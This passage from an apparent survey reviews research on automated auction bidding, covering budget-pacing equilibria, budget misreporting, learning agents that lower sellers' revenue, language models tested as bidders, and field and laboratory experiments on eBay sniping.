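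Afiouni and Kroer also test how far the link to competitive equilibrium extends beyond auctions for one ad at a time. A search page sells several ranked positions at once, and they show that in first-price auctions for these positions, a pacing equilibrium need not be a market equilibrium. Other good properties still hold in a wide class of systems where the platform picks the allocation with the highest total of scaled bids and each buyer pays what they bid. Under mild conditions on values and possible allocations, a pacing equilibrium in these systems exists, has a unique set of multipliers and is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Pacing for ranked positions can therefore be efficient, with unique multipliers, even if its prices are not competitive in the strict sense.

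### Several competitive outcomes in second-price auctions

Under the second-price rule, a winner pays the highest scaled bid among the other bidders. Conitzer and colleagues prove that a pacing equilibrium exists here too and that each one corresponds to a competitive equilibrium. But the same market can have several pacing equilibria with very different revenue.

Their example has four ads and three advertisers. The first and second advertisers have $1 each, and the third has $100. Ad 1 is worth $100 to the first advertiser and $1 to the second, and Ad 2 is worth $1 to the first and $100 to the second. The first two advertisers each value Ad 3 at $99. The first and third advertisers each value Ad 4 at $100.

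In one equilibrium, the second advertiser's multiplier is 0.01 and the other two multipliers are 1. The first advertiser wins Ad 1 for $0.01 and Ad 3 for $0.99, and the second wins Ad 2 for $1. The third wins Ad 4 but pays $100 for it, because the first advertiser's full bid sets the price. Revenue is $102. In the other equilibrium, the first advertiser's multiplier is 0.01 instead. The first two advertisers swap roles in the auctions for Ads 1 to 3. The first now bids only $1 for Ad 4, so the third wins it for $1, and revenue is $3.

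The advertisers have the same values and budgets in both cases, and all prices are competitive, but the seller gets $102 in one case and $3 in the other. Because more than one set of prices is competitive, predicting that agents will restore competitive prices is not enough to know which outcome to expect. Here the third advertiser gains or loses $99 depending on which multipliers the others choose.

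Adding a bidder can also lower the seller's revenue, which cannot happen under first-price pacing. In another of their examples, an advertiser with a budget of $10.10 values three ads at $100, $200 and $10. A rival who values the first ad at $101 wins it for $100. The advertiser gets the second ad for free because nobody else wants it, and pays $1 for the third because another bidder values it at $1. Total revenue is $101. Then a newcomer bids $11, $10 and $1 on the three ads. The second ad now costs the advertiser $10, nearly its whole budget, so its agent cuts all its bids to a tenth of its values. The rival then pays only $11 for the first ad, and total revenue falls to $22.

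These examples are contrived, and Conitzer and colleagues found that markets with more than one equilibrium were very rare among those they generated at random. The generated markets had at most ten bidders and fourteen ads, because their method cannot solve larger ones.

### Autobidders alongside traditional bidders

So far every advertiser has had the same kind of agent. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World*, consider markets with two kinds of bidder, neither of which has a budget. Autobidders maximize the total value of the ads they win, without paying more than that value in total. Traditional bidders maximize profit and can bid as far below their values as they like.

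For each mix, they measure how bad an equilibrium can be with the price of anarchy, which is the total value of the ads to their winners in the worst equilibrium divided by the highest total that any allocation could produce. If the price of anarchy is 1/2, total value in equilibrium is always at least half the maximum, and in some market it equals half or comes arbitrarily close.

| Who is bidding | First-price auctions | Second-price auctions |
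|---|---|---|
| Traditional bidders only | 1 − 1/e², about 0.865 | 1 |
| Both kinds | about 0.457 | 1/2 |
| Autobidders only | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second-price figures assume that nobody uses a bidding strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another.

The guarantee on total value in first-price auctions is weakest when only some bidders are automated. This resembles the dip in the seller's revenue at partial adoption in the camera auction, but we can't tell from total value who loses. To find that out, we have to examine each of the worst cases that Deng and colleagues construct separately.

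In an example with only autobidders, one advertiser values the first of two ads at $1.00 and the second at nothing, while another values only the second, at $0.99. No one competes for the first ad, so the first agent wins it for free. It can then spend up to $1.00 without exceeding its limit, and it bids $1.00 on the second ad, which is useless to its user. The other agent can't match this without paying more than the ad is worth. Total value is $1.00 instead of $1.99. In another equilibrium, both agents bid zero and each wins the ad its user wants for free. Compared with that equilibrium, each advertiser is about $1.00 worse off and the seller is $1.00 better off.

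The worst mixed case works the same way, except that the bidder who loses out is a traditional bidder, who values the first ad at $1.00. The autobidder's user values only the second ad, at about $0.55, and gets it for free. The agent then spends the spare $0.55 on random bids for the first ad. It spreads them so that the traditional bidder, who has to weigh a better chance of winning against a higher price, can do no better than bid zero and win 16% of the time. Total value is about $0.71 out of a possible $1.55.

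| | Both ads go free to whoever values them | Worst mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional bidder's surplus | $1.00 | $0.16 |
| Autobidder user's surplus | $0.55 | $0 |
| Seller's revenue | $0 | $0.55 |

In this example, the manual bidder loses to an agent, as the uneven-adoption claim predicts, but only the seller gains. In the camera auction, by contrast, sniping moved money from the seller to the agent's user. The outcomes differ because the agents have different goals. A sniping agent keeps what it saves for its user, while a value-maximizing agent uses what it saves on one ad to buy another.

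Both examples depend on an agent spending money on ads that have no value to its user, which its goal permits but does not reward. They show how low total value can fall but are poor evidence of how often it does. If the seller can predict the highest value for each ad and sets that prediction as a minimum price, the guarantee improves with the accuracy of the prediction. By Deng and colleagues' formula, predictions that are never too high and never less than half the true value raise the mixed-market guarantee from 0.457 to about 0.65. Winning advertisers then have to pay at least the minimum price, so part of the improvement goes to the seller.

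### Whether agents reach the equilibrium

An equilibrium predicts prices only if agents reach it. In practice, an agent doesn't know its rivals' budgets and adjusts its multiplier as it spends its own.

Conitzer and colleagues show that in second-price auctions, agents that keep switching to their best multiplier can cycle. In their example, the first advertiser has $60, the second has $1,300, and six ads are for sale. The first advertiser's bid sets a price of $1,300 for the ad the second advertiser wants most, so buying it takes the second advertiser's whole budget. To afford it, the second agent scales down its bids, which makes another ad cheap enough for the first agent. The first agent buys that ad and cuts its own multiplier to about 0.49 to stay within $60, lowering the price of the expensive ad to $635. The second agent can now afford to bid in full and takes the other ad back. The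 first agent then returns to its old purchases and multiplier, and the price goes back up to $1,300.

An equilibrium exists in this market, but agents that update this way never find it. When Conitzer and colleagues instead used a published algorithm that adjusts the multiplier a little after each auction, the outcome was close to an equilibrium they had computed in advance, and closer still when the agents started from the computed multipliers.

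First-price auctions are easier. Afiouni and Kroer prove that multipliers converge to an approximate equilibrium when each agent adjusts its multiplier based only on what it has spent, provided that payments respond strongly enough when all bids rise or fall together. The proof requires small random changes to the bids, which prevent a tiny difference between two bids from switching a whole block of ads from one advertiser to another. Under a weaker condition on payments, they prove only that the agents' average behaviour over time approaches equilibrium, so prices could still swing.

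Advertisers also divide their budgets among platforms. Li and Tang study buyers who give each platform a share of the budget in proportion to the value it delivered last time. If the platforms use plain first-price auctions with pacing agents, prices converge to the competitive equilibrium of the whole market. Buyers have good reason to keep to this rule because it gets them at least half of the best result they could achieve. Platforms have less reason to keep their auctions plain. A platform can add bonuses or penalties to particular bids to steer ads in a way that attracts more of the next round's budgets. Li and Tang show that a platform doing this alone can raise its revenue to at most five times the competitive level. If all platforms do it, the market reaches a different equilibrium, which is about as fair to buyers as the competitive one unless a few platforms dominate.

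All these agents adjust one number by a fixed rule. Agents that learn how to bid by trial and error are a separate problem.

### Advertisers who misstate their budgets

Pacing agents take the budget as given, but the advertiser chooses what budget to report. In the 100-slot example, B's surplus was zero with a $40 budget and $1.43 with a $10 budget. Even if B has $40, it can get the better result by telling the agent that its budget is $10.

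Feng and colleagues analyse this as a two-layer game. Advertisers choose what budget and maximum bid to declare, the agents reach the first-price pacing equilibrium for those declarations, and the advertisers judge the outcome by their true profit. Once B has understated its budget, A has a reason to do the same, because each dollar A withholds also lowers the price of the slots. By their formula, the advertisers' equilibrium for the 100 slots has A declaring a budget of $24.69 and B declaring $19.75. The price is about $0.44 per slot, and the seller receives $44 instead of $80.

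A buys about 56 slots and has a surplus of $30.86, and B buys 44 and has a surplus of $15.80. Compared with honest declarations, each advertiser is almost $16 better off, the seller is about $36 worse off, and nearly $4 of value is lost because B gets slots that A values more. The advertisers have not agreed on anything, and their agents follow the pacing rule exactly. The agents do not shade bids themselves, but the advertisers bring shading back by understating their budgets.

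A higher price can also be stable. If A and B each had at least $80 to spend and both declared $80, A would buy every slot at $0.80, and neither advertiser would gain by declaring something else. Revenue can therefore settle at either $80 or $44 with the same two advertisers and the same agents.

There may also be no stable set of declared budgets. Feng and colleagues give an example with two ads and two advertisers with $0.50 each. Each advertiser values one ad at $1.00 and the other at $0.50, and they prefer different ads. If both declare their true budgets, each buys its favourite for $0.50. But either could declare $0.25 and still get it, because the other's agent bids only half as much for that ad as for its own favourite. The other advertiser can then lower its declared budget too. If both declared zero, either could take both ads for next to nothing, so that isn't stable either.

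Such behaviour has a limited effect on efficiency. Whenever the declared budgets are stable, liquid welfare, the total amount that advertisers are willing and able to pay for the ads they receive, is at least half its highest possible level. This guarantee depends on advertisers being able to declare a budget. If they can set only a maximum bid, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers, since a cap on each bid does not protect them from an unexpectedly large bill. Again, the guarantee does not cover the seller's revenue, which fell by almost half in the 100-slot example.

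Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024) find in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* that in first-price auctions with one multiplier per advertiser, nobody gains by misstating a budget or a cost target. This differs from the result of Feng and colleagues because the two papers assume that advertisers have different goals. In Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth's model, advertisers want as much value as possible within the limit and don't care about money saved, so understating the budget only loses them ads. The advertisers of Feng and colleagues want profit, so they welcome a lower price even if it means fewer ads. Which result applies depends on whether a company's advertising department gets to keep what it doesn't spend.

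Even value-maximizing advertisers can gain by misreporting under other rules. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove this for second-price auctions and for first-price auctions in which agents can vary the multiplier from ad to ad. In their second-price example, an advertiser who declares half the true budget is certain to win more ads than in the worst equilibrium that could follow from declaring the full budget. They add that the one-multiplier rule might tempt advertisers to cheat by splitting one campaign into several with different limits, which their model does not cover.

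Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, consider that test too strict, because it compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of lying. They compare the worst result of honesty with the worst result of lying, and likewise for the best results. By that standard, an advertiser in a second-price auction never gains by declaring a cost target below the true one. If agents have to use one multiplier for all ads, the proof covers only two advertisers, and it does not extend to budgets.

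Advertisers have less incentive to misstate their values or budgets when they face more competitors. If all advertisers value a slot at $1.00 and have plenty of money, the calculation that gave $0.44 for A and B gives a price of $0.50 with two advertisers and $0.90 with ten. The price is higher with ten because each advertiser's declared budget has less effect on it. In simulations by Conitzer and colleagues with four or more bidders, almost none could gain by scaling their declared value or budget up or down. But nearly all of those bidders were short of money, so they had less to gain from a lower price than advertisers who could afford every ad they wanted.

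## Theory and simulation of agents that learn or pool bids: when sellers lose

Some bidding agents, unlike pacing agents, learn by trial and error which bids are profitable, and some services hold the maximum bids of many users at once. If every bidder uses such an agent or service, there are no manual bidders to lose out, but the seller may still earn less than the competitive price. This outcome would contradict both the competitive-price claim and the uneven-adoption claim, which attributes low prices to bidders who lack agents.

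### A losing agent with nothing to learn from

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study two users who each report a value to a learning agent. The agents then bid against each other many thousands of times for the same type of item, and the users' values never change. Each agent uses a standard method called multiplicative weights. The agent starts with equal weight on every bid from zero up to the reported value and draws its bids at random in proportion to the weights. After each auction, it calculates what every possible bid would have earned against the rival's actual bid and shifts weight toward the bids that would have earned more.

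Suppose the item is worth $1.00 to one user and $0.50 to the other, and the auctions are second-price. Honest bids would give a price of $0.50, the lowest competitive price. In the simulation the winner paid about $0.27 on average. This happens in four steps:

1. At first both agents bid more or less at random, and the low-value agent wins a few auctions.
2. The low-value agent keeps bidding the full $0.50 some of the time. Whenever it does, a lower bid from the high-value agent loses an auction that a higher bid would have won at a profit. The high-value agent soon stops making such low bids and wins every auction.
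3. The winner pays the rival's bid, so all the high-value agent's bids above $0.50 earn the same. They end up evenly spread between $0.50 and $1.00.
4. The low-value agent now loses whatever it bids. Every bid earns zero, so its weights stop changing, and its bids stay spread from zero to $0.50. The higher ones are somewhat more common, because they earned something in the early auctions.

The low-value agent's bid sets the price, and nothing pushes that bid up to $0.50. The seller loses $0.23 per auction, all of which goes to the high-value user. The item still goes to the user who values it more, so no value is lost overall. The agents haven't colluded, since the losing agent gains nothing from the low price.

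Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the price averages below the lower value for any two users with different values. They also cite an earlier result that agents learn to bid their true values if they all first bid at random for long enough, because the low-value agent then gets more experience of winning and can learn that bidding its full value is best. They expect sellers to lose less in real advertising auctions, which can have many bidders whose values vary.

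### Users who exaggerate to their own agents

When the price is below the second-highest value, users have a reason to misreport their values to their own agents. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, the item is worth $0.40 to the first user and $0.50 to the second. If both report honestly, the second user wins and the first gets nothing. If the first user reports $1.00, the agents behave as they did above. The first user wins nearly every auction at an average of $0.27 and gains about $0.13 each time. Exaggerating more increases the gain, because an agent with a higher ceiling bids below $0.50 less often at the start, giving the rival's agent fewer chances to learn to bid high.

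The second user loses nearly every auction, and each loss wastes $0.10 of value because the item goes to someone who values it less. Both users have equally good agents, so uneven adoption doesn't explain the second user's losses.

The second user would gain little by exaggerating in return. That user would have to report more than $1.00 to win. The first user's agent would then lose, with bids spread from zero to $1.00, and the price would average at least $0.50, which is all the item is worth to the second user. Many combinations of reports are stable in this way, so Kolumbus and Nisan do not predict the seller's revenue. When one report is very high, revenue is close to half the lower report.

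### How the first-price rule changes the result

In first-price auctions, the same two agents reach the competitive price. If one values the item at $1.00 and the other at $0.50, the high-value agent learns to bid just above $0.50 and wins.

To see why, suppose the agents' bids settled into a range that started well below $0.50. If both agents sometimes bid the lowest amount in the range, each would do better to bid one step more and win outright instead of tying. If only one agent bid that low, its lowest bid would always lose, although a higher bid could have made a profit. Learning agents abandon such bids, so the range moves up until it reaches $0.50. The winner pays its own bid, so it has no reason to bid much more than $0.50.

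Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for two learning agents whose bids settle into a stable pattern and that rarely repeat a bid that has done clearly worse than another. Users then face, in effect, an honest second-price auction, so they gain nothing by misreporting.

Without the restriction on the learning method, agents can pass the usual test of a good learner while the seller gets less than half the competitive price. Suppose both users value the item at $1.00, and their agents always match each other's bids, choosing equally often among $0, $0.46, $0.64 and $0.73. The price averages $0.46, and both agents pass the test because, in hindsight, no single fixed bid would have earned either one more. Someone would have to program the agents to bid this way, because agents with the restricted learning method do not settle on these bids.

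First-price auctions also protect the seller less well when a page has two ad slots. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, the top slot gets twice as many clicks as the bottom one, and both users value a click equally. If both report their value honestly, the seller gets 31% of the total value. But each user can gain by misreporting, and in the stable outcome one exaggerates as much as possible while the other reports 54% of the true value. The seller's share then falls to 11%, and the users keep the rest. Each user would prefer to be the one who exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money.

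### Agents that learn only from the bids they make

Simulations in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) produced the opposite ranking of the two formats. Two agents each valued an item at $1.00 and could bid from $0.05 to $0.95 in steps of $0.05. After each auction, each agent received only its own result. In runs of up to a million auctions, the price settled at $0.95 under the second-price rule and averaged $0.24 under the first-price rule.

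These agents use Q-learning, which estimates what each possible bid will earn now and in later auctions. Each agent usually makes the bid with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another at random. It then updates only the estimate for the bid it made.

Suppose two agents each bid $0.30 in a first-price auction for an item worth $1 to each of them. Each wins half the time and earns $0.35 an auction on average. One agent tries $0.35 and wins every time, earning $0.65. The other now earns nothing, tries other bids, and eventually settles on $0.35 too. Each then wins half the time but earns only $0.325 on average. Their estimates of what a $0.30 bid earns still date from when both bid $0.30, so that bid looks better, and both drift back to it. The price keeps moving up and down at a low level.

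Under the second-price rule, an agent that outbids its rival pays the rival's bid, so it has no reason to lower its own. The rival values the item just as highly and can always profit by bidding more, so it keeps learning, unlike the low-value agent in Kolumbus and Nisan's example.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations for the low bids in first-price auctions. When both agents started at $0.40, second-price bids still climbed back to the top while first-price bids stayed low. The results were also much the same when agents could experiment only one step up or down. However, adding an artificial pull toward lower bids made second-price bids fall too. This supports the idea that first-price bids stay low because the winner has an incentive to lower its bid.

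The problem nearly disappeared when agents learned the lowest bid that would have won, because they could then update every estimate after every auction. An agent whose rival had moved to $0.35 could see that $0.30 would now lose. First-price bids settled near $0.90. Google began giving bidders this information when it moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz caution that agents able to remember rivals' past bids might use the information to collude.

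Additional competition helped less. With three agents, bids were still low if the agents gave enough weight to future earnings. When the simulation added a random outside bid between zero and $1.00, the two agents mostly bid $0.60 to $0.65, although they would have earned the most by keeping to $0.50.

### How far the results depend on the agents

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat 2023, revised March 2026) finds no such gap between the formats for Q-learning agents. Rawat simulated 1,024 markets with two or four agents who all valued the item at $1.00, varying ten features of the markets and agents. After 100,000 auctions, the average price was $0.82 in first-price auctions and $0.81 in second-price auctions. The results may differ partly because Rawat's agents started out bidding entirely at random and experimented much more than Banchio and Skrzypacz's.

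The number of bidders affected revenue most. Going from two to four agents raised revenue by about $0.17. Revenue fell by about $0.09 when agents gave heavy weight to future earnings, and rose by about $0.04 when agents were shown the previous winning bid.

In Rawat's other simulations, second-price auctions earned sellers more when agents based each bid on information about the item's value and learned which bids were profitable, while first-price auctions earned more when agents paced their spending to stay within a budget. Rawat also warns that bids lowered to conserve a budget can look like collusion in auction records but call for the opposite remedy.

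Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2026), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, test three other common learning methods. Epsilon-greedy mostly repeats the bid with the best average result, Exp3 draws bids at random but favours those that have done well, and Thompson sampling acts on random draws from its beliefs about what each bid will earn. Three agents bid in 10 million auctions. Each agent had a new value in every auction and saw only its own result. The bids came close to the equilibrium that the researchers had computed separately, both with every method and when agents using different methods competed.

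| Simulation | Bidders | Auctions | What an agent learns after each auction | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolumbus and Nisan | 2, with different fixed values | up to 5 million | what every bid would have earned | competitive in first-price, lower in second-price |
| Banchio and Skrzypacz | 2, with the same fixed value | up to 1 million | its own result | competitive in second-price, much lower in first-price |
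| Rawat, Q-learning with fixed values | 2 or 4, with the same fixed value | 100,000 | varied | about the same in both |
| Bichler and colleagues | 3, with new values each time | 10 million | its own result | near equilibrium in both |

These studies differ in several ways at once, so it is unclear from the table which difference matters most. Of the same two auction formats, either can be better for the seller, depending on how the agents learn. The most extreme losses occur in auctions with two bidders whose values never change. These conditions are more likely for a narrow type of ad with few interested advertisers than for a popular item on eBay.

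### Agents that maximize return on investment

The agents of Bichler and colleagues bid close to equilibrium but still earned the seller less in first-price auctions, because they maximized return on investment (profit divided by price). An agent that values an ad at $1.00 and pays $0.50 makes a profit of $0.50, a return of 100%. If it pays $0.25, its profit rises by half to $0.75, but its return triples to 300%. It therefore bids lower than an agent that maximizes profit, losing more auctions to win the others at lower prices.

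In a second-price auction, honest bidding is still the best strategy, as it is for agents that maximize profit, so revenue is the same with either goal.

Suppose two advertisers have values equally likely to be anything from zero to $1.00, and the minimum bid is $0.05. By Bichler and colleagues' formulas, an agent with a value of $1.00 bids about $0.50 in a first-price auction if it maximizes profit and $0.25 if it maximizes return. When both agents maximize return, the seller's average revenue is about $0.18, compared with $0.34 in a second-price auction. With three bidders, the averages are $0.39 and $0.50, and with five they are $0.63 and $0.67.

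The advertiser with the highest value still wins, so the advertisers gain everything the seller loses. Low first-price revenue therefore doesn't prove that agents have colluded. Bichler and colleagues add that their results don't rule out collusion in real ad markets, where values, budgets and competitors keep changing.

### A service that holds many users' bids

A service that bids for many users can lower prices even if its agents learn nothing. *When Snipers Become Predators* describes how a sniping service could do this to a seller who lists the same product, such as a stroller, day after day. The service has all its users' maximum bids and can see the highest outside bid. In what economists call bid rotation, it lets the users willing to pay more than that take turns winning, each for one increment above the outside bid.

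Suppose the seller in the camera example has a second, identical camera to sell the next day. A would pay up to $100 and B up to $90, and both use the same service. C would pay up to $60 and bids by hand. If the service enters everyone's maximum, A wins the first camera at $90 and B wins the second at $60. If it leaves out B's bid on the first day, A also pays $60, so the seller gets $30 less and A saves $30. B still gets the second camera for $60, and C loses both auctions either way.

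But $60 is still a competitive price for two cameras, because at any price between $60 and $90 exactly two people want one. The seller has lost only the chance to charge A more than B. The price would drop below the competitive range only if the service had more users than the seller has cameras. If D also used it and would pay $85, the competitive price would be at least $85. D would get no camera despite being willing to pay far more than $60, and could do better by bidding without the service. So the scheme relies on the seller listing the product often enough for every user to get a turn.

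The article presents this as hypothetical and gives no example of a service that has done it. Advertising agencies that bid for rival clients have the same kind of information.

Two bidders could also take turns without any service, as long as each can see who won the last auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz show that this is easier in second-price auctions than in first-price ones. In a second-price auction, the bidder whose turn it is bids $0.95 and the other bids $0.05, so the winner pays $0.05. A bidder who tried to win out of turn could at best tie and pay $0.95. In a first-price auction, the winner has to bid low to pay little, so the other bidder can win out of turn at a low price. The arrangement then holds only if both bidders care enough about future auctions. The Q-learning agents in the simulations couldn't learn to take turns because they kept no record of who had won.

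### Language models as bidders

Shah and colleagues tested five language models in auctions with three bidders and compared their bids with published experiments on people. Each auction was a single event, and the models received no feedback from earlier ones, so they had no opportunity to learn to keep prices down. In a separate test, the models saw past results, but their bidding didn't improve noticeably.

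For three larger models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash), first-price auctions were harder than second-price auctions, as they are for people. An ascending price also brought bids closer to the theoretical ideal wherever there was enough data. However, the models often erred in the opposite direction from people. In second-price auctions, 67% of people's bids were above the item's value to them. When the models missed the value by more than 2%, GPT-4o bid too low 81% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash always did. Such low bids reduce the seller's revenue.

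GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from August 2025, was the newest of the five. Its bids differed from the ideal by an average of 0.2% in second-price auctions and 0.1% in first-price auctions with private values. If all bidders used agents this accurate and met only once, a second-price auction would produce almost exactly the competitive price.

AI companies can also be the bidders, competing for the right to answer a user's request. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* shows that if they bid strategically, a first-price auction can lose up to 37% of the total value, because the best-suited AI doesn't always win. If a second bidder's value for the request is always at least half the average top value, the loss is at most 18%. The proof covers a single auction in equilibrium, so it doesn't cover agents that learn from past results.

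Markets with language models on both sides can lose value even after several rounds. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), 11 buyers and 11 sellers could each trade one unit per round for five rounds. The agents could see all previous offers and trades but not each other's price limits. These limits ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, so the competitive outcome was six trades a round at $2.00.

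| Model | Trades in the last round | Average price in the last round | Share of possible gains achieved, by round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 79% to 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 58% to 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 36% to 67% |

This experiment copies one run with people in 1962, in which last-round prices varied around $2.00 by 3.5%. With GPT-5.4 mini, which came closest, they varied by 11.7%.

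GPT-5.4 did worst because its agents kept improving their offers by a cent and rarely accepted the other side's offer. Many rounds ended before all the profitable trades were made, so both buyers and sellers lost potential gains. More time per round might have allowed more trades. Struski and colleagues also caution against treating prices above the competitive level as evidence that language models collude, because agents may miss the competitive price without colluding.

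## Controlled experiments with people and bidding software

In the camera auction, a sniping agent was worth $29 to a bidder who had the only one. To measure what an agent is worth on a real site, Ely and Hossain bid in 566 eBay auctions of newly released DVDs in August and September 2004.

The researchers chose 20 popular films and decided in advance what a DVD of each was worth to them, using four levels of value that recent auctions suggested would win about 90%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the time. In 294 auctions they bid the full value on the first day. In the other 272, Bidnapper, a sniping service, bid it for them in the last five seconds. They alternated between the two methods in the order in which sellers listed the DVDs, which works much like random assignment.

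In an ordinary auction, nobody else knows what the item is worth to the winner, so outsiders can't calculate the winner's surplus. Ely and Hossain set that value themselves, so they could calculate the surplus by subtracting the price, including shipping, from it.

| | Bid on the first day | Agent's bid in the last seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions | 294 | 272 |
| Share won | 47.6% | 52.6% |
| Average number of rival bidders | 2.48 | 3.90 |
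| Average surplus, counting losses as zero | $1.25 | $1.41 |

The estimated gain from sniping was about 18 cents an auction, after allowing for differences in the opening price, shipping cost and seller. That is about 1% of the average value bid, $14.05, but about 14% of what early bidding earned. Bidnapper's subscription fee has not been subtracted from this gain.

Even the 18-cent gain from sniping is uncertain. It is statistically significant only if the test allows for correlated errors within the August and September rounds, and two rounds are too few for such a test to be reliable. When Ely and Hossain analyzed the four value levels separately, sniping still earned more, but the difference was not significant.

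### Two effects that nearly cancel

The gain was small because an early bid has a drawback and a benefit of similar size. The drawback is that it provokes incremental bidders into raising their bids. When Ely and Hossain sniped, the highest rival bid was $1.13 to $1.54 lower, depending on which other factors they allowed for. Sniping would not have changed that bid if every rival had entered a true maximum.

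An early bid has the benefit of deterring rivals. Several sellers usually had the same film on sale at once, so anyone who saw a bid on one copy could try for another. The table shows far fewer rivals in the auctions with early bids, but this alone is weak evidence of deterrence, because an early bid also keeps people with low limits out of the record. To account for this, Ely and Hossain counted everyone who had bid before the last minute, including themselves when they had bid early. Sniped auctions still had about 0.3 more bidders. Among the auctions with early bids, those with higher bids drew fewer people.

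The same effect appears in auctions without any rival, where early bids earned $3.63 on average against $2.71 for sniping, although the winner pays the opening price either way. Suppose two copies of a film open at a low price and one other person wants it. If the experimenters have already bid on the first copy, that person will bid on the second, and the experimenters get a cheap DVD. If they plan to snipe, the person has no reason to avoid the first copy. The sniped auctions without rivals are therefore more often those where a high opening price has deterred all other bidders.

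Ely and Hossain then model a market with two copies on sale at once. An early bid earns more than a snipe if all rivals enter their true maximum and look for the cheaper copy, but a snipe earns more if all rivals bid incrementally. A sniping agent's value therefore depends on how many people still bid incrementally, and it can be negative when nobody does. They suggest that the two methods earned nearly the same on eBay because bidders can switch to whichever pays better.

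### Who paid for the sniper's gain

Sellers received 31 to 40 cents less when the experimenters sniped, or 2.3% to 2.9% of the average final price of $13.61. That loss was about twice the sniper's gain. Rival bidders gained part of the other half, and the rest was lost because some DVDs went to a bidder who valued them less. The experiment cannot measure these two parts separately, because only the rivals know what they would have paid.

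Sniping raised the chance of winning by 9 to 13 percentage points. It lowered the price Ely and Hossain paid in the auctions they won by 20 cents at most, and the drop was insignificant once they compared copies of the same film. The agent therefore helped mainly by winning more often. In roughly one sniped auction in ten, it won a DVD that a rival would have won with more time to respond. The uneven-adoption claim predicts this harm to manual bidders. The harm was probably small for a mass-produced DVD, since a losing bidder could usually try for another copy, which would not be possible with a one-off antique.

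### Two smaller tests on eBay

*Measuring the Benefits to Sniping on eBay* (Gray and Reiley, 2004) compared prices in pairs of auctions. In each pair, the same seller offered two identical items, such as video games, toy cars or sets of coins, and the auctions closed within a day of each other. Gray and Reiley bid on one item several days before the close and had software bid the same amount on the other item ten seconds before the close. They started with 70 pairs and analysed 59. They dropped six because someone had outbid them, and eBay removed another five on suspicion of piracy.

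The sniped item cost 2.54% ($0.50) less on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9.25% less to 4.17% more, so sniping may not have lowered the price. The average saving is close to the loss that Ely and Hossain measured for sellers.

This design could not detect extra wins, which were the main benefit in the DVD experiment. Gray and Reiley bid the shop price or the price in a collector's guide, usually well above the winning price, so they won nearly every auction. They also excluded the few pairs in which they lost an item, although they had lost five items with early bids and only three with snipes.

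*When Snipers Become Predators* follows one experienced eBay buyer before and after the buyer started using JbidWatch, a free program for sniping, or bidding at the last moment. The buyer sniped by hand at first, could no longer do so reliably after having children, and then switched to the program. With the program, the buyer won 20 auctions at an average of $16 and lost 11. This win rate was not significantly different from the buyer's rate when sniping by hand before having children.

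The buyer bid in far more auctions than before, so the program mainly saved time. According to *When Snipers Become Predators*, the buyer never lost an auction because a rival had better timing, and six of the 11 losses were by $0.50. But $0.50 is eBay's bid increment at most of these prices, so a loss by that amount shows only that the buyer had the second-highest maximum, and the winner might have been willing to pay much more. One person's record also has no control group, and the number of rivals and items on eBay changed over the same years.

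### Sniping in the laboratory

Researchers on eBay can control only their own bids, but in the laboratory Ariely and colleagues could set the closing rule, the number of bidders and each bidder's value for the item. They recruited 30 groups of six people and paired them at random for a series of auctions. Each person was assigned a value between $6 and $10 for the item, and the winner received that value minus the price in cash. Nobody had bidding software, but a late bid in the hard-close auctions worked like a sniping agent's bid.

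People who placed more early bids earned less under a hard close, but the link was weak, with correlations of −0.17 when late bids always registered and −0.11 when a fifth of them failed. Under a soft close, there was no significant link. Ely and Hossain object that the number of early bids is a poor measure of early bidding because it groups people who entered their true value once with people who raised their bids a little at a time, and only the second group may have lost money. The laboratory result therefore supports sniping against incremental bidders but does not show how much sniping earns compared with a single early bid at one's true value.

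Of these experiments, the hard-close version in which all late bids registered comes closest to full adoption of sniping. In the median auction, the seller received 99.4% of the second-highest value. In the last nine auctions, the person with the higher value won 98% of the time. When a fifth of late bids failed, that share was 88%, and median revenue was slightly lower ($6.62 compared with $6.73). These results support the competitive-price claim, provided late bids register.

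The closing rule changed how much people could learn from the price during an auction. Under a soft close, experienced bidders had pushed the price above 90% of its final level before the late bids came in. Under a hard close with reliable late bids, the price at that stage was less than half its final level, so somebody deciding whether the auction was worth following would learn little from it.

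Ariely and colleagues also ran sealed-bid auctions, which eBay's auctions would resemble if everyone sniped. These raised the least revenue of the four versions, with a median of 97.2% of the second-highest value. In the first seven or so auctions, people bid well below their values and learned that they had bid too little only after the auction ended. With experience, they bid close to their values. If agents made eBay's auctions effectively sealed, newcomers bidding by hand would probably make the same mistake, but agent users who entered their true maximum would not.

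### When people think the rival is a computer

People may bid differently simply because they know that a rival is a computer. Timm Teubner, Marc Adam and Ryan Riordan tested this with 120 bidders, according to the Smith School of Business's *Robot Auction Bidders Are Such Buzzkills*. Each participant bid against either two people or two computers. The computers replayed bids that people had made earlier, so the rivals' bidding was the same in both cases.

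People bid less against computers than against other people. Heart rate and skin conductance measurements also showed stronger emotions in people competing against other people. More aroused bidders took more risks with their bids when they faced human rivals, but not when they faced computers.

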